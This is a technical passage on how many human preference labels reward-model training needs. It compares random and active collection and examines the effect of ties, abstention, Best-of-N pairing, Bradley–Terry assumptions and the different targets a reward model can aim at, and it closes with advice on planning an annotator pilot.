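The totals don't show how many labels a real project would need. With 100 features, random collection would need about 10^66 labels, but practical reward models can be trained on far fewer because they rely on much stronger assumptions than smoothness.

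### Why the learner keeps paying for ties

The proof that active querying gains nothing uses data with a few slight preferences scattered among exact ties. For the example above, it divides the feature space into 160,000 cubes with sides of 0.22. In most cubes, annotators are equally likely to choose either response. In the rest, they favor one response with a margin of about 0.22, and both the cubes with a preference and its direction are chosen at random. The pairs lie only in the middle of each cube, so η can change between cubes without breaking the smoothness assumption, and labels in one cube reveal almost nothing about the next.

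With ties left out and β = 1, up to about 22% of the cubes may lean by only 0.22 or less. Naming the wrong winner in all of them adds up to 0.22 × 0.22 = 0.05 to the error. Detecting a margin of 0.22 takes about 20 labels. Because the learner cannot tell in advance which cubes lean, it has to collect 20 labels in nearly all 160,000 cubes, or about 3.2 million in total. If the vote in a cube is level after ten labels, the cube may be tied or may lean slightly. More labels would show which, but they are wasted if the cube is tied.

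When the margin condition counts ties, tied and nearly tied cubes make up at most about 22% of the total. The learner can settle the clearer regions early, in larger blocks, and then concentrate on the remaining cubes. There are about 36,000 of these, and labeling each one 20 times gives the 716,000 labels.

This construction needs sβ to be at most d because the expected number of leaning cubes is r^(−(d−sβ)), where r is the side of a cube. If sβ exceeded d, this number would fall below one.

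The theorem describes an extreme case of preference data. At ε = 0.05, about 78% of the pairs in this construction are exact ties, and the share approaches 100% as ε shrinks. Even the best possible classifier would disagree with annotators on more than 47% of pairs. A developer would have little reason to train a reward model on such data by any method.

### A fixed share of ties

Kpotufe and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for data with a given share ε₀ of exact ties. Their algorithm starts with large cubes and labels some pairs in each. It drops the cubes where one answer clearly wins and splits the others into smaller cubes. Tied cubes never drop out. If the same β describes the remaining near-ties, the excess error is at most a constant times

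(ε₀/n)^(s(β+1)/(2s+d)) + n^(−s(β+1)/(2s+d−sβ)),

again without logarithms. In terms of cubes, at the finest level the learner still labels a share of about ε₀ + ε^α of them, while random collection labels all of them. The saving is therefore roughly 1/(ε₀ + ε^α). For the same example:

| Exact ties | Labels on near-ties | Labels on ties | Total | Saving over 3.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 716,000 | 0 | 716,000 | 4.5 |
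| 10% | 716,000 | 320,000 | 1,036,000 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 716,000 | 960,000 | 1,676,000 | 1.9 |

The proof keeps only the larger of the two label counts, which would make the totals 716,000 with 10% ties and 960,000 with 30%. The difference is less than a factor of two, which is too small to detect from a bound with unspecified constants.

With ties, active collection still saves a constant factor, but the saving levels off as ε falls. Without ties, the saving rises from a factor of 4.5 at ε = 0.05 to 32 at ε = 0.001. With 10% ties, it rises only from 3.1 to 7.6 and cannot exceed 1/ε₀, which is 10. With 30% ties, the limit is 3.3.

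Ndjia Njike and Siebert (2023), in *Nonparametric active learning for cost-sensitive classification*, found the same two regimes for problems in which some mistakes are worse than others. They put the change between regimes at a tie share of about n^(−sβ/(2s+d−sβ)), which is n^(−1/9) here. The effect of ties dominates after about 50,000 labels if 30% of comparisons are ties, and after about a billion if 10% are. They also prove a lower bound that contains the tie share and matches their algorithm up to a logarithmic factor, so no way of choosing pairs can avoid the effect of ties in the worst case.

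The algorithm of Kpotufe and colleagues is impractical because it divides its budget equally among a long series of guesses at s, the unknown smoothness of η. It would split 716,000 labels into about 2,200 runs of 326 labels each.

### When random pairs seldom fall near the boundary

When random pairs cover the feature space evenly, active querying loses another advantage, its ability to seek out regions that random pairs seldom reach. If some parts of the space near the boundary are sparse, random collection can guarantee only a rate of n^(−s(β+1)/(2s+d+sβ)) in the worst case. Kpotufe and colleagues show that active querying still achieves n^(−s(β+1)/(2s+d)), even when the margin condition leaves out ties. In the running example, random collection needs 14.3 million labels and active querying needs 3.2 million, again a factor of 4.5.

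For preference data, this may matter more than the savings on near-ties. Suppose one pair in a thousand comes from a prompt where a helpful answer shades into a harmful one. Random sampling would take about 50,000 labels to collect 50 on such pairs. An active learner could instead search the unlabelled pool for them and request only those 50 labels. The gain depends on the learner recognizing these pairs from their features alone, and on the pairs contributing enough to the error to justify the search.

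### Where ties come from

If reward gaps have a continuous density, as in the Bradley–Terry examples with normally distributed rewards, exact ties have probability zero and active collection keeps its faster rate. Ties become common when quality has discrete levels. Two answers to an arithmetic problem may both be correct, two programs may pass the same tests, and two refusals may differ only in wording. If only correctness matters and 80% of responses are correct, 68% of random pairs are tied. Ties also occur when people's preferences between two responses are evenly divided. A developer can run a pilot to measure how often annotators report ties, and then has three ways to limit their effect.

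#### Letting annotators answer "tie"

Adding a third answer makes each comparison a choice among three labels, and it helps only if enough annotators use it. Yuan, Zhao and Kpotufe (2024) proved in *Regimes of No Gain in Multi-class Active Learning* that with several labels, active querying can lose its advantage when the most probable label is not unique, even if other labels are less probable.

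Suppose that on tied pairs 60% of annotators answer "tie" and 20% choose each response. "Tie" then leads by 0.4, and on the order of six labels are enough to identify it as the most common answer, however small the target error. If only 20% answer "tie" and 40% choose each response, the two responses share first place and ties again remove the saving.

Allowing a "tie" answer also does little to separate an exact tie from a slight preference. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the reward gap but should not change the chance of a "tie" answer. So if that chance varies smoothly with the gap, it barely changes when the gap is near zero. The learner can use "tie" answers to stop collecting comparisons for close pairs in general, but this is right only if the developer accepts a reward model that treats those pairs as ties.

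#### Letting the learner abstain

A model that may abstain from naming a winner does not have to resolve close pairs. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, give a classifier a penalty of 1/2 − p for each abstention, slightly less than the average error of a coin flip. If p = 0.01, the penalty is 0.49. They require the classifier's total error, including these penalties, to be at most ε above the error of the best classifier in the class, which is not allowed to abstain.

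When annotators split 51–49 on a pair, finding the preferred response takes on the order of 2,500 labels. Even then, the best classifier disagrees with 49% of annotators, so a model that abstains with a penalty of 0.49 has the same expected loss without using any labels.

Like other learners guided by disagreement, their algorithm buys labels only on pairs where the surviving classifiers disagree. If two surviving classifiers disagree on many pairs but have nearly the same error, each must be wrong on about half of the disputed pairs. Abstaining there is cheaper than finding out which classifier is better. The number of labels is of the order of

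(disagreement coefficient) · d/p² · log²(d/(pε)),

apart from a smaller term for the permitted chance of failure, with d again the VC dimension. If the coefficient is bounded, the count grows only with the square of a logarithm as ε shrinks, and the theorem requires no margin condition. It also holds when the class does not contain the best possible classifier.

The factor 1/p² makes this result weaker than it sounds. At p = 0.01, that factor alone is 10,000, as large as the simplified random-collection figure of 1/ε² for ε = 0.01. Raising p to 0.1 cuts the factor to 100, but the best policy then abstains whenever between 40% and 60% of annotators prefer the first response. In the source with evenly spread reward gaps, it would abstain on 20% of pairs.

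If someone eventually has to decide those pairs, part of the saving is lost. When margins are spread evenly near zero, flipping a coin on every pair with a margin below 2p adds about p² to the ordinary excess error. To keep this near ε, p must be near √ε, and 1/p² then becomes 1/ε, the rate that active querying already achieves at β = 1. Abstention helps more when the developer can leave close pairs undecided, which a reward model can do by giving both responses nearly the same score, so that later training favours neither strongly.

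The algorithm rarely abstains when no pair is close. If every absolute margin is at least h and p is at most h/4, it abstains on at most a fraction 4ε/h of the pairs. With h = 0.24, this bound is about 17% at ε = 0.01 and 1.7% at ε = 0.001.

*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) points out that the gain disappears if the learner must match the best classifier that can abstain, rather than one that cannot. The learner would then have to determine whether a preference lies just inside or just outside the band where abstaining is best, which again takes on the order of 1/ε² labels.

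#### Generating pairs that are rarely tied

The developer can also avoid ties before anyone labels them. In Best-of-N sampling, a language model produces N responses to a prompt and a judge picks the best. The developer then pairs that response with the worst or with a random one of the others. In the example where 80% of responses are correct, a random pair is tied 68% of the time. The best and worst of four responses are tied 41% of the time, and the best and worst of sixteen 3% of the time.

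Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that larger N widens the reward gaps a model learns but concentrates the comparisons on fewer kinds of pair, so responses of middling quality are seldom compared with each other. In their synthetic experiment, larger N did better when data were scarce. With 8,192 pairs or more, N = 2 did as well or better, and at 131,072 pairs it outperformed N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

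On prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so they contained no human noise. The accompanying theory also assumes no rewards are tied.

The fourfold reduction in pairs also does not reduce human work fourfold. Pukdee and colleagues say that finding the best of N takes about log₂ N comparisons, or four for N = 16. But four is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which needs 15 comparisons in total. At 15 per prompt, the smaller dataset would take 30,720 human judgments. The method saves labels only if a person can pick the best of sixteen in one judgment, or if an existing model proposes the pair and a person judges it once.

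Removing near-ties along with exact ties also raises β, which can weaken the case for active querying when the star number is infinite.

### Do ties matter as much for parametric models?

Kpotufe and colleagues left open whether ties have the same effect in parametric settings, where the classifiers have a finite VC dimension. Ndjia Njike and Siebert listed this case as future work. Other results partly answer the question.

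Zhu and Nowak assume that the learner has a class of functions that contains η itself, which is a stronger assumption than one about the winners alone. For every pair, their algorithm keeps an interval of values that η could still take. It requests a label only if the interval contains one half and extends more than γ from it on at least one side, where γ corresponds to p. Because all pairs share the same parameters, labels on other pairs also narrow the interval on a tied pair. The learner can therefore abandon a tie without collecting separate labels for it, as it would have to do for each cube in the nonparametric case.

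They prove that this learner keeps roughly its usual guarantees even when exact ties are common. The result covers Bradley–Terry models whose score is a weighted sum of features. In these models, the version of the disagreement coefficient that Zhu and Nowak use is at most about the number of features, up to logarithmic factors, wherever the pairs come from.

A learner that queries every pair whose winner is still in doubt can keep querying tied pairs. For any sufficiently large budget B, Zhu and Nowak construct a problem on which every such learner has an excess error at least on the order of 1/B, while their own learner reaches the much smaller target ε.

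Hanneke's 2025 theorem also allows ties, because it needs no margin condition. Its saving is inversely proportional to ν, the error of the best classifier in the class. If 30% of pairs are exact ties and the best classifier disagrees with annotators on 28% of the others, ν is about 0.35, and the saving is a factor of about 2.9 if the constants are one. Like the saving in the nonparametric case with a fixed share of ties, this saving does not grow as ε shrinks.

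Neither result covers the case where the class contains a rule that picks the right winners but η is otherwise unrestricted. A small calculation suggests that ties can still reduce the saving from active collection there. Suppose there are only two candidate rules, "the longer answer wins" and "the shorter answer wins". Exact ties make up 90% of pairs. The other 10%, scattered unpredictably, all lean the same way with a margin of 0.1. The wrong rule then has an excess error of 0.01. With one label per random pair, the overall split is only 50.5 to 49.5, and detecting it takes on the order of 10,000 labels. Asking 100 annotators about each pair makes a leaning pair easier to detect. Since one pair in ten leans, about 1,000 labels might be enough, plus an allowance for false alarms. But a developer could get the same saving by drawing pairs at random and collecting 100 votes on each, so the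 saving comes from repeating labels, and choosing the pairs adaptively adds little to it.

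## Deciding what the reward model must get right

Excess error is an average over the source of pairs in which each wrongly predicted winner counts in proportion to the pair's margin. A developer may want something else from a reward model, and that changes which labels are worth buying. Suppose three responses to a prompt have true rewards of 2.0, 1.9 and 0. A model that scores them 1.0, 1.1 and 0 misorders only the top two, which are nearly tied. This adds 0.017 to the average error over the three pairs, and choosing the highest-scored response loses 0.1 of reward. The model also roughly halves the distance between the good responses and the bad one. Another model scores them 2.0, 0 and 0.1. It ranks the best response first, but its average error is 0.25 because it misorders the other two, a pair on which 87% of annotators agree.

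A developer can therefore aim for at least four different things:

- the right winner on typical pairs, with mistakes weighted by margin;
- the right winner on every pair, however close;
- accurate reward values, or at least accurate reward gaps;
- the best response to each prompt.

### Typical pairs when Bradley–Terry holds

The minimax rates assume no formula for η, but developers who train reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. If that model is correct, random collection does much better than those rates. The following is a calculation from standard results, not a published theorem.

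Suppose that Bradley–Terry holds exactly, that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the developer fits the weights by logistic regression to n random comparisons. Ge and colleagues restate a bound for this case and extend it to other noise curves. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average of (fitted gap − true gap)² ≤ constant · (d + log(1/δ))/n.

The fitted reward gaps are therefore wrong by about √(d/n). Labels on clear pairs also help reduce this error, because the formula relates the size of the majority to the size of the gap. If 88% of annotators agree on one pair and 73% on another, the first gap is twice the second, and both percentages help determine the same weights.

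The model names the wrong winner only if its error is larger than the true gap. Wrong winners are thus mostly confined to pairs with gaps up to about √(d/n). These make up a share of about (d/n)^(β/2), and each mistake costs a margin of at most about half of √(d/n). Multiplying the two and leaving out constants gives

excess error ≈ (d/n)^((1+β)/2).

At β = 1 this is d/n, so random collection needs about d/ε labels. Active querying has the same exponent when the learner does not know the link, the function that turns reward gaps into preference probabilities. For other values of β, random collection needs about d · ε^(−(2−2α)) labels, which also matches the active rate for α up to 1/2. With d = 100, ε = 0.01 and constants set to one, the minimax figures were 100,000 random labels and 10,000 active ones, but 10,000 random labels are enough if the learner has the right formula for the link.

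A lemma by Audibert and Tsybakov makes the last step precise. It requires that, for almost every pair, the chance of misjudging η by more than u is at most a constant times exp(−c · a · u²), where a measures the amount of data (here n/d). The excess error is then at most a constant times a^(−(1+β)/2). Their proof sorts pairs into bands, each covering margins twice as large as the one before. The share of pairs in a band grows only as a power of the margin, while the chance of picking the wrong winner falls exponentially, so the band nearest to a tie contributes most to the bound. Exact ties do not affect the bound, because the lemma uses the version of the margin condition that excludes them.

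This lemma requires slightly more than a bound on the average squared error. In the worst case, all the error is on near-tied pairs, and the excess error at β = 1 shrinks only as (d/n)^(2/3). The faster rate requires errors of similar size on almost all pairs, which is a reasonable assumption if near-tied pairs have much the same mix of features as the others.

### What active selection can still improve

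In logistic regression, a label on a pair with preference probability η provides η(1 − η) units of statistical information about the reward gap. This is 0.25 for an exact tie and less for a clear pair. It averages 0.18 when the two responses have normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1. With d features and n labels, the fitted gaps then have a variance of about d/(0.18n), and the excess error is about 0.39 · d/n. An active learner that labels only near-ties raises the average information per label to about 0.25, which cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1.4. No pair can provide more than 0.25, so if the features are bounded, no selection rule can improve the exponent of n in the excess error.

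Mussmann and Liang (2018) proved a general version of this result in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*. Uncertainty sampling labels the examples whose predicted class is least certain. They analysed a variant that trains a rough logistic model on random labels, then labels examples near its decision boundary, along with a few random ones. Let Err be the error of the model that unlimited data would produce. If the features that determine the prediction are independent of the others and symmetric around the boundary, random sampling eventually needs between 1/(4·Err) and 1/(2·Err) times as many labels as uncertainty sampling. The best classifier for the normal source disagrees with annotators on about 27% of pairs, which gives a factor between 0.9 and 1.8. At an error of 5%, the factor would be between 5 and 10.

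Their experiments agree with the theory. On 21 public classification datasets, with budgets of 1,000 labels, uncertainty sampling reduced the number of labels needed by at least a factor of three whenever the final error was below 10%. They also cite tests by Geifman and El-Yaniv on image classifiers, which found a sixfold saving at 1% error, a twofold saving at 10% and none at 35%. Human comparisons, with disagreement rates of 25% or more, are close to the high-error end of this range, where the saving disappears.

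Even a 1.4-fold reduction in labels can be worthwhile. Liu and colleagues list the number of features that various language models supply to a reward model, from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. Many models with 7 billion parameters supply 4,096. With that many features, reaching an excess error of 0.01 would take about 159,000 labels on random pairs, or 116,000 on near-tied pairs. At $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison, the difference is roughly $57,000 to $68,000. In practice, the reward may depend mainly on far fewer directions than the model has features, which would reduce both label counts.

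Larger savings are possible when random pairs cover the features unevenly. In *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues (2015) studied models fitted by maximum likelihood, including logistic regression, assuming the model is correct. They showed that with n labels, the expected loss in log-likelihood is proportional to T/n, where T depends on how the labels are distributed over the pool. For random draws, T equals the number of parameters. Their lower bound also scales as 1/n however the examples are chosen, so selection can reduce only T.

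Suppose each of 100 kinds of prompt has its own weight. One kind makes up 90.1% of the source, and the other 99 make up 0.1% each. Random collection gives T = 100. The best allocation labels each kind in proportion to the square root of its frequency, which reduces T to 16.6, about a sixth of that. The common kind then receives 23% of the labels instead of 90%.

This saving hardly depends on adaptive querying, because a developer who knows how common each kind is could fix the allocation before collecting any labels. The best allocation for logistic regression generally depends on the unknown weights, but Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that a small random batch followed by one planned batch comes close to the best possible result. Two batches are also much easier to manage with an annotation company than a new choice after every label.

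The same formula shows how much the number of comparisons needed depends on the target. The table gives rough calculations for the normal source with 100 features, assuming that near-tied pairs vary in their features as much as other pairs do.

| Target | Labels on random pairs | Labels on chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Excess error of 0.01 | 3,900 | 2,800 |
| Average loss of 0.01 in reward when picking the better of two responses | 7,800 | 5,600 |
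| Typical error of 0.1 in a reward gap | 55,000 | near-ties leave the scale unknown |
| Wrong winner on 1% of pairs | 280,000 | 200,000 |
| Right winner on every pair in a pool of 10,000 | about 18 billion | at least 130 million |

### When the formula is wrong

Random collection gets its good exponent from clear pairs, but these show where close pairs stand only if the formula connecting them is right. In the earlier example of choosing between a long and a short answer, the reward gap is modeled as a linear function of the question's complexity. Complexity levels 0, 1 and 2 are equally common, and the long answer wins 24%, 44% and 94% of comparisons, respectively. A linear rule can predict all three winners by switching to the long answer between levels 1 and 2.

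Logistic regression on random pairs does not learn that rule. With unlimited labels, its predictions approach 18%, 56% and 88%, so it predicts the wrong winner at level 1. This happens because the near-unanimous verdicts at level 2 pull the whole curve upwards. The mistake adds 0.04 to the error, and more random labels will not remove it. A learner that concentrates on levels 1 and 2 fits 44% and 94% exactly and predicts all three winners correctly.

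The cause could be a wrong link (preference probabilities that do not follow the logistic curve) or unusual noise on clear pairs, such as careless clicks. A verdict against a very clear favourite pulls on the fitted weights about twice as hard as a verdict on a tie with the same features, so a small share of careless annotators can distort the model. In a simulation, Luo and colleagues replaced the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training pairs with random values between 40% and 60%, and their reward model's performance became worse and more variable. Unlike careless clicks on clear pairs, this noise shrinks every margin by the same proportion and leaves the true winners unchanged, so it mainly raises the number of labels needed. With 80% of pairs replaced, the margins fall to a fifth of their original size and training takes about 25 times as many labels.

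While selecting datasets, Mussmann and Liang found two real ones on which uncertainty sampling reached an error at least one percentage point below that of a model trained on the full training set. They left these out because their theory compares methods that converge to the same error. They need the logistic formula to be correct only in a thin slice around the boundary for active learning to converge to the right model.

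A developer who distrusts the formula can instead fit a rule that uses only the winners. The minimax rates then apply again, so active querying regains its advantage. A middle way is to keep regression but assume less. According to *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025), guarantees for regression-based classifiers, with random or chosen labels, have depended on the model class containing the true function. The paper proves comparable guarantees under a weaker condition, roughly that wherever annotators clearly favour one response, the best-fitting model favours it too. The example with three levels slightly violates even this condition at level 1.

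A reward function that is too flexible has a similar effect, because labels on one pair then provide little information about others. If we assume only that η is smooth in eight features, with s = 1 and β = 1, halving the excess error takes 32 times as many random labels, or about 23 times as many active ones if there are no exact ties. With a correct linear model, it takes twice as many labels of either kind. A neural reward model lies between these cases. Training only the last layer on fixed features makes it linear, but developers usually train the whole network, so the features change during training and the calculation with d features is only a guide.

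### Every pair

Ge and colleagues measure error by the share of pairs in which the model ranks the response with the lower true reward first, so a mistake on a near-tie counts as much as any other. They prove that, under this measure, no passive learner can succeed efficiently on every source of pairs if the noise varies continuously around a tie, as it does under Bradley–Terry.

The proof uses a source that always returns the same near-tied pair. For a target error ε, the pair's preference probability lies within e^(−1/ε) of one half. At ε = 0.1, that is within 0.005 percentage points of an even split, and finding the winner takes on the order of a hundred million labels. Until then, the learner has about an even chance of being wrong about this pair, and therefore about every pair the source supplies.

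Weighting errors by margin removes the difficulty. The pair's margin is less than 0.0001, so a model that ranks the pair wrongly has an excess error below 0.0001 and meets the target without any labels. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer active selection from a pool, because if the pool contains only that pair, active selection needs just as many labels as random sampling. A learner that constructs its own pairs could avoid the problem by constructing clearer ones.

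For more ordinary sources, Ge and colleagues show that random collection works even when every mistake counts equally. They assume that the features are spread out in every direction, with few extreme values, and are neither concentrated near a plane nor absent from the region around zero. Bradley–Terry noise then satisfies the Tsybakov condition, and an existing algorithm for noisy linear classification finds a good model from a number of random labels that grows as a power of d/ε. The power is of order 1/α, with an unspecified constant, so the result shows that learning is feasible but not exactly how many labels it requires.

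The table gives a better idea of how many labels are needed when the link is known. The share of pairs on which the model picks the wrong winner falls only as √(d/n) at β = 1, while the excess error falls as d/n. With 3,900 labels, the excess error is only 0.01, but the model still picks the wrong winner on about 8% of pairs. Reducing that share to 1% takes about 70 times as many labels, nearly all of which go toward improving decisions on pairs where annotators have little preference.

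Active querying helps most when the developer wants the reward model to pick the right winner in every pair. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) give an example with d kinds of pair, each depending on its own weight. The reward gap is a small number g for one kind and 1 for all the others. Determining the winner of a pair takes on the order of 1/gap² labels, so the near-tie needs about 1/g² labels and the other kinds need about one each.

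A method that reduces uncertainty about all the gaps equally keeps labelling the clear kinds until the near-tie is settled, so it needs about d/g² labels, where d is the number of kinds and g is the gap in the near-tie. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule stops labelling a kind once its winner is clear, so it needs only about d + 1/g². With d = 100 and g = 0.1, the first method needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Random collection spreads its labels like the first method if all 100 kinds are equally common.

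The omitted factors are large but affect both methods. With the constants in the proof and 95% confidence, the figures become about 9.7 million and 170,000, and the ratio stays close to 50. These are guarantees based on cautious confidence intervals, so a real project might need far fewer labels.

The near-tie that takes so many comparisons to decide hardly affects the average error. It makes up 1% of pairs and has a margin of 0.05, so getting it wrong adds 0.0005 to the excess error. A developer aiming for an excess error of 0.01 could ignore it. The fifty-fold saving therefore applies when the goal is to get every winner right, and a developer with another goal should not expect it.

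Zhao and Jun also require that no pair is exactly tied, and the number of labels needed depends on the smallest gap in the pool, which tends to shrink as the pool grows. Among 10,000 random pairs from the normal source, the smallest gap is typically about 0.00018, and even a learner that targets its labels perfectly would need over a hundred million of them to resolve it. Getting every pair right is a sensible target for a short list of comparisons that matter individually, such as pairs that test a safety rule. For a large pool, the developer would have to exempt gaps below some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, the hardest remaining pair would take on the order of 100 labels.

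### Reward values

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still be wrong about how much better the preferred response is. These differences matter because reinforcement learning, as Liu and colleagues describe, maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. If the reward model overstates the benefit of a confident tone relative to that of accuracy, the trained language model will give up too much accuracy to sound confident.

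The overall scale matters less, because doubling every reward gap has the same effect as halving the penalty. A developer can correct for a wrong scale by tuning the penalty experimentally, but not for wrong proportions between features. Someone who uses the scores directly, for example to predict what share of users would prefer a response, also needs the right scale.

Near-ties provide little information about the scale of the rewards. If two responses are exactly tied, doubling every reward leaves the predicted preference at 50%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative about the scale when the reward gap is 2.4, which corresponds to 92% agreement. A pair with a gap of 0.1 carries about 1/176 as much information about it. In Mussmann and Liang's analysis, uncertainty sampling also learns the size of the weights slowly, which is harmless in their setting only because the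 size doesn't affect the predicted winners. Random collection includes clear pairs automatically, but a developer who uses active selection and needs calibrated rewards should add them on purpose.

Recovering the individual weights also requires pairs that vary in every relevant direction. Ge and colleagues give an extreme example without noise, in which one response in every random pair is better on every feature. If all the weights are known to be nonnegative, that response is certain to win, so the labels give no information about the ratios between weights. Under Bradley–Terry, the same pairs can be informative. A 70% majority implies a reward gap of 0.85 and a 90% majority a gap of 2.2, so noise with a known form can make learning easier. But the random pairs must still separate the features. If two features always change together, no number of labels can determine their individual weights.

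Ge and colleagues' active algorithm constructs the pairs that people compare. Without noise, it uses about d · log(√d/ε) questions to estimate the weights to within a distance ε of their true values. With noise, it repeats each question and takes the majority answer. The number of repetitions is proportional to 1/(p − 1/2)², where p is the chance of a correct answer when the reward gap is ε/√(d−1).

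For Bradley–Terry, p exceeds one half by about a quarter of that gap, so each question needs on the order of 16(d − 1)/ε² labels. Random collection also scales as 1/ε², because its weights are accurate to about √(d/n) if the features vary enough. The paper concludes that its active bound is much better than the passive one, but its comparison replaces 1/(p − 1/2)² with an expression that barely changes with ε. That replacement does not follow from the theorem.

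With 10 features and ε = 0.1, for example, the active algorithm needs on the order of 14,400 labels for each question and asks about forty different questions, so it needs more than half a million labels in total. Logistic regression needs only about 25,000 random labels for the same accuracy if the features of random responses are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Stopping a vote early when the answer is clear would reduce the number of labels the active algorithm needs, but the final question in each direction is always close to a tie.

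The algorithm's main advantage is that it can cover features that rarely differ between random pairs. Suppose only one random pair in a hundred differs in whether the answer cites a source, and the other weights are already known. Estimating the weight of citations to within about 0.2 takes about 100 labels on pairs that differ in citation, or about 10,000 on random pairs. This reduction can be far larger than the factor of 1.4 from choosing near-ties, and the learner doesn't need to react to individual verdicts to achieve it.

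### The best response

In best-of-N sampling, only the response that the reward model ranks first matters, so the natural measure is regret, the true reward lost when that response is not the best one. Zhao and Jun object that regret does not capture the finer distinctions a reward model should make. This objection matters for reinforcement learning, which compares responses of every quality, but less for a system that shows users only the top-ranked response.

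Luo and colleagues' margin condition is designed for this target. For any one alternative to the best response, it limits the share of prompts on which annotators prefer the best response by only a small margin. Near-ties among inferior responses don't affect the condition, but two equally good best responses violate it, even though either would be a correct choice.

Luo and colleagues' regret bound assumes this condition, which raises the exponent of the mean squared reward error from 1/3 to 1/(3 − 2α). As α approaches 1, the bound becomes proportional to the mean squared error. The bound also applies to actively collected data.

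A short argument gives better exponents. The response the model scores highest has an estimated reward at least as high as that of the best response, so choosing it loses no more true reward than the sum of the errors in the two scores. Averaging over prompts gives an exponent of 1/2 without any margin condition. With the condition, mistakes also become rare when the best response has a clearly higher reward, and the exponent rises to 1/(2 − α), or 2/3 at α = 1/2. If the mean squared error is 0.01 and the constants are one, Luo and colleagues' bound on regret at α = 1/2 is 0.1, while the bound from this argument is about 0.05. With a correct linear model and similar errors on all responses, regret at β = 1 is again proportional to d/n, so random collection has the same exponent here as for typical pairs.

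Picking the best of many responses produces more near-ties at the top. If sixteen responses have independent, normally distributed rewards, the best two are almost tied about three times as often as a random pair. This raises the constant C but leaves β at 1. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly tied responses also loses little reward.

Luo and colleagues also derive a rate for neural networks that assumes only a smooth reward function. In the notation used here, regret falls as

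n^(−s/((d+2s)(3−2α))),

apart from logarithms. With s = 1, d = 8 and α = 1/2, the exponent is 1/20, so halving the guaranteed regret takes about a million times as many labels. The upper bound probably overstates the difficulty considerably, since its rate for the squared reward error is slower than the usual one for smooth functions. In their simulations, networks with a wide range of depths and widths had nearly the lowest regret observed when trained on about 16,000 comparisons.

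The neural-network result assumes that the comparisons connect all the responses well enough. Luo and colleagues treat responses as points in a graph and link two responses whenever the data compare them. Suppose annotators compare formal answers only with other formal answers, and casual answers only with casual ones. The data may then rank each group perfectly without showing which answer is best overall. Randomly pairing answers across the groups solves this, as would deliberately choosing comparisons between them. If only a few comparisons connect the groups, the bound is finite but large.

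Active querying can help more when the model cannot transfer what it learns from one response to another. If a single prompt has sixteen responses with unrelated rewards, random comparisons use most labels on responses that have no chance of being the best. For normally distributed rewards, comparing only the top two would determine the gap between them with about a twentieth of the labels. The learner must first find those two, so the actual reduction is smaller. Active querying helps less when the reward model uses shared features, because a comparison between two poor responses also helps to estimate the weights used to rank the good ones.

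## Measuring annotator noise in a pilot

The label counts so far assume particular noise levels, such as a best possible classifier that disagrees with annotators on 27% of pairs. Real annotators may be more consistent than that or much less consistent, and they may disagree for reasons that the Bradley–Terry model leaves out. A developer can learn a good deal about how much annotators disagree, and why, from a small pilot on random pairs before deciding how to spend the rest of the budget.

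### What to collect

Suppose the developer draws 300 pairs at random from the intended source and asks four randomly assigned annotators about each. At $1.30 to $1.55 per label, this costs between $1,560 and $1,860. The pairs have to be random because, under a selection rule, the results would describe the selected pairs instead of the source.

Four labels are too few to tell which response annotators prefer in a close pair. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a formula for comparisons between two models, and by that formula, detecting a 56–44 preference with 90% power takes about 730 judgments. But the pilot only has to estimate averages over pairs. With 300 pairs and four labels each, it can estimate the rate at which two annotators agree to within about three percentage points.

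The order of the two responses should also be random. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Annotators may favour what they read last, or stronger models may have happened to supply more of the second responses. Randomising the order separates these explanations. It also turns position bias into noise, which would shrink the margin of a near-tie by only about 1% even if position caused the whole difference.

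Annotators should see some pairs again after a few days, with the order reversed. A few other pairs should contain two identical responses, or one that is obviously worse, to catch people who click without reading. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both checks in a study where people rated how similar two responses were. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, and 46 of 48 ratings of identical responses received the maximum score. Preferences are probably less stable than similarity ratings, so a developer should not expect results this consistent.

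Finally, annotators should be able to answer "tie" and to say whether a preference is slight or strong. The developer should store each annotator's answers separately. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) combines several annotators' answers into one number by counting each tie as half a vote for each side. Indifference and opposed preferences can then produce the same number, and the difference between them matters for planning the collection.

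### From agreement to error rates

Two random annotators both choose the first response with probability η², and both choose the second with probability (1 − η)². The sum of these is (1 + m²)/2. Averaging over pairs gives

agreement rate = (1 + E[m²])/2,

where E[m²] is the average squared margin. An agreement rate of 75% therefore means E[m²] = 0.5.

The error rate of the best possible classifier is (1 − E|m|)/2, which depends on the average absolute margin instead. Because no absolute margin exceeds 1, E|m| lies between E[m²] and its square root, here between 0.5 and 0.71, so the error rate is between 0.15 and 0.25. It is lowest if every pair splits about 85–15, and highest if half the pairs are unanimous and half are exact ties.

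The table applies Hanneke's saving of about 1/ν to these error rates. It assumes that the model class contains the best possible classifier and sets the constants to one. If the class is too limited to contain that classifier, ν is higher and the saving is smaller.

| Agreement between two annotators | E[m²] | Error of the best possible classifier | Saving without a margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|
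| 60% | 0.2 | 0.28–0.40 | 2.5–3.6 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 0.23–0.35 | 2.9–4.4 |
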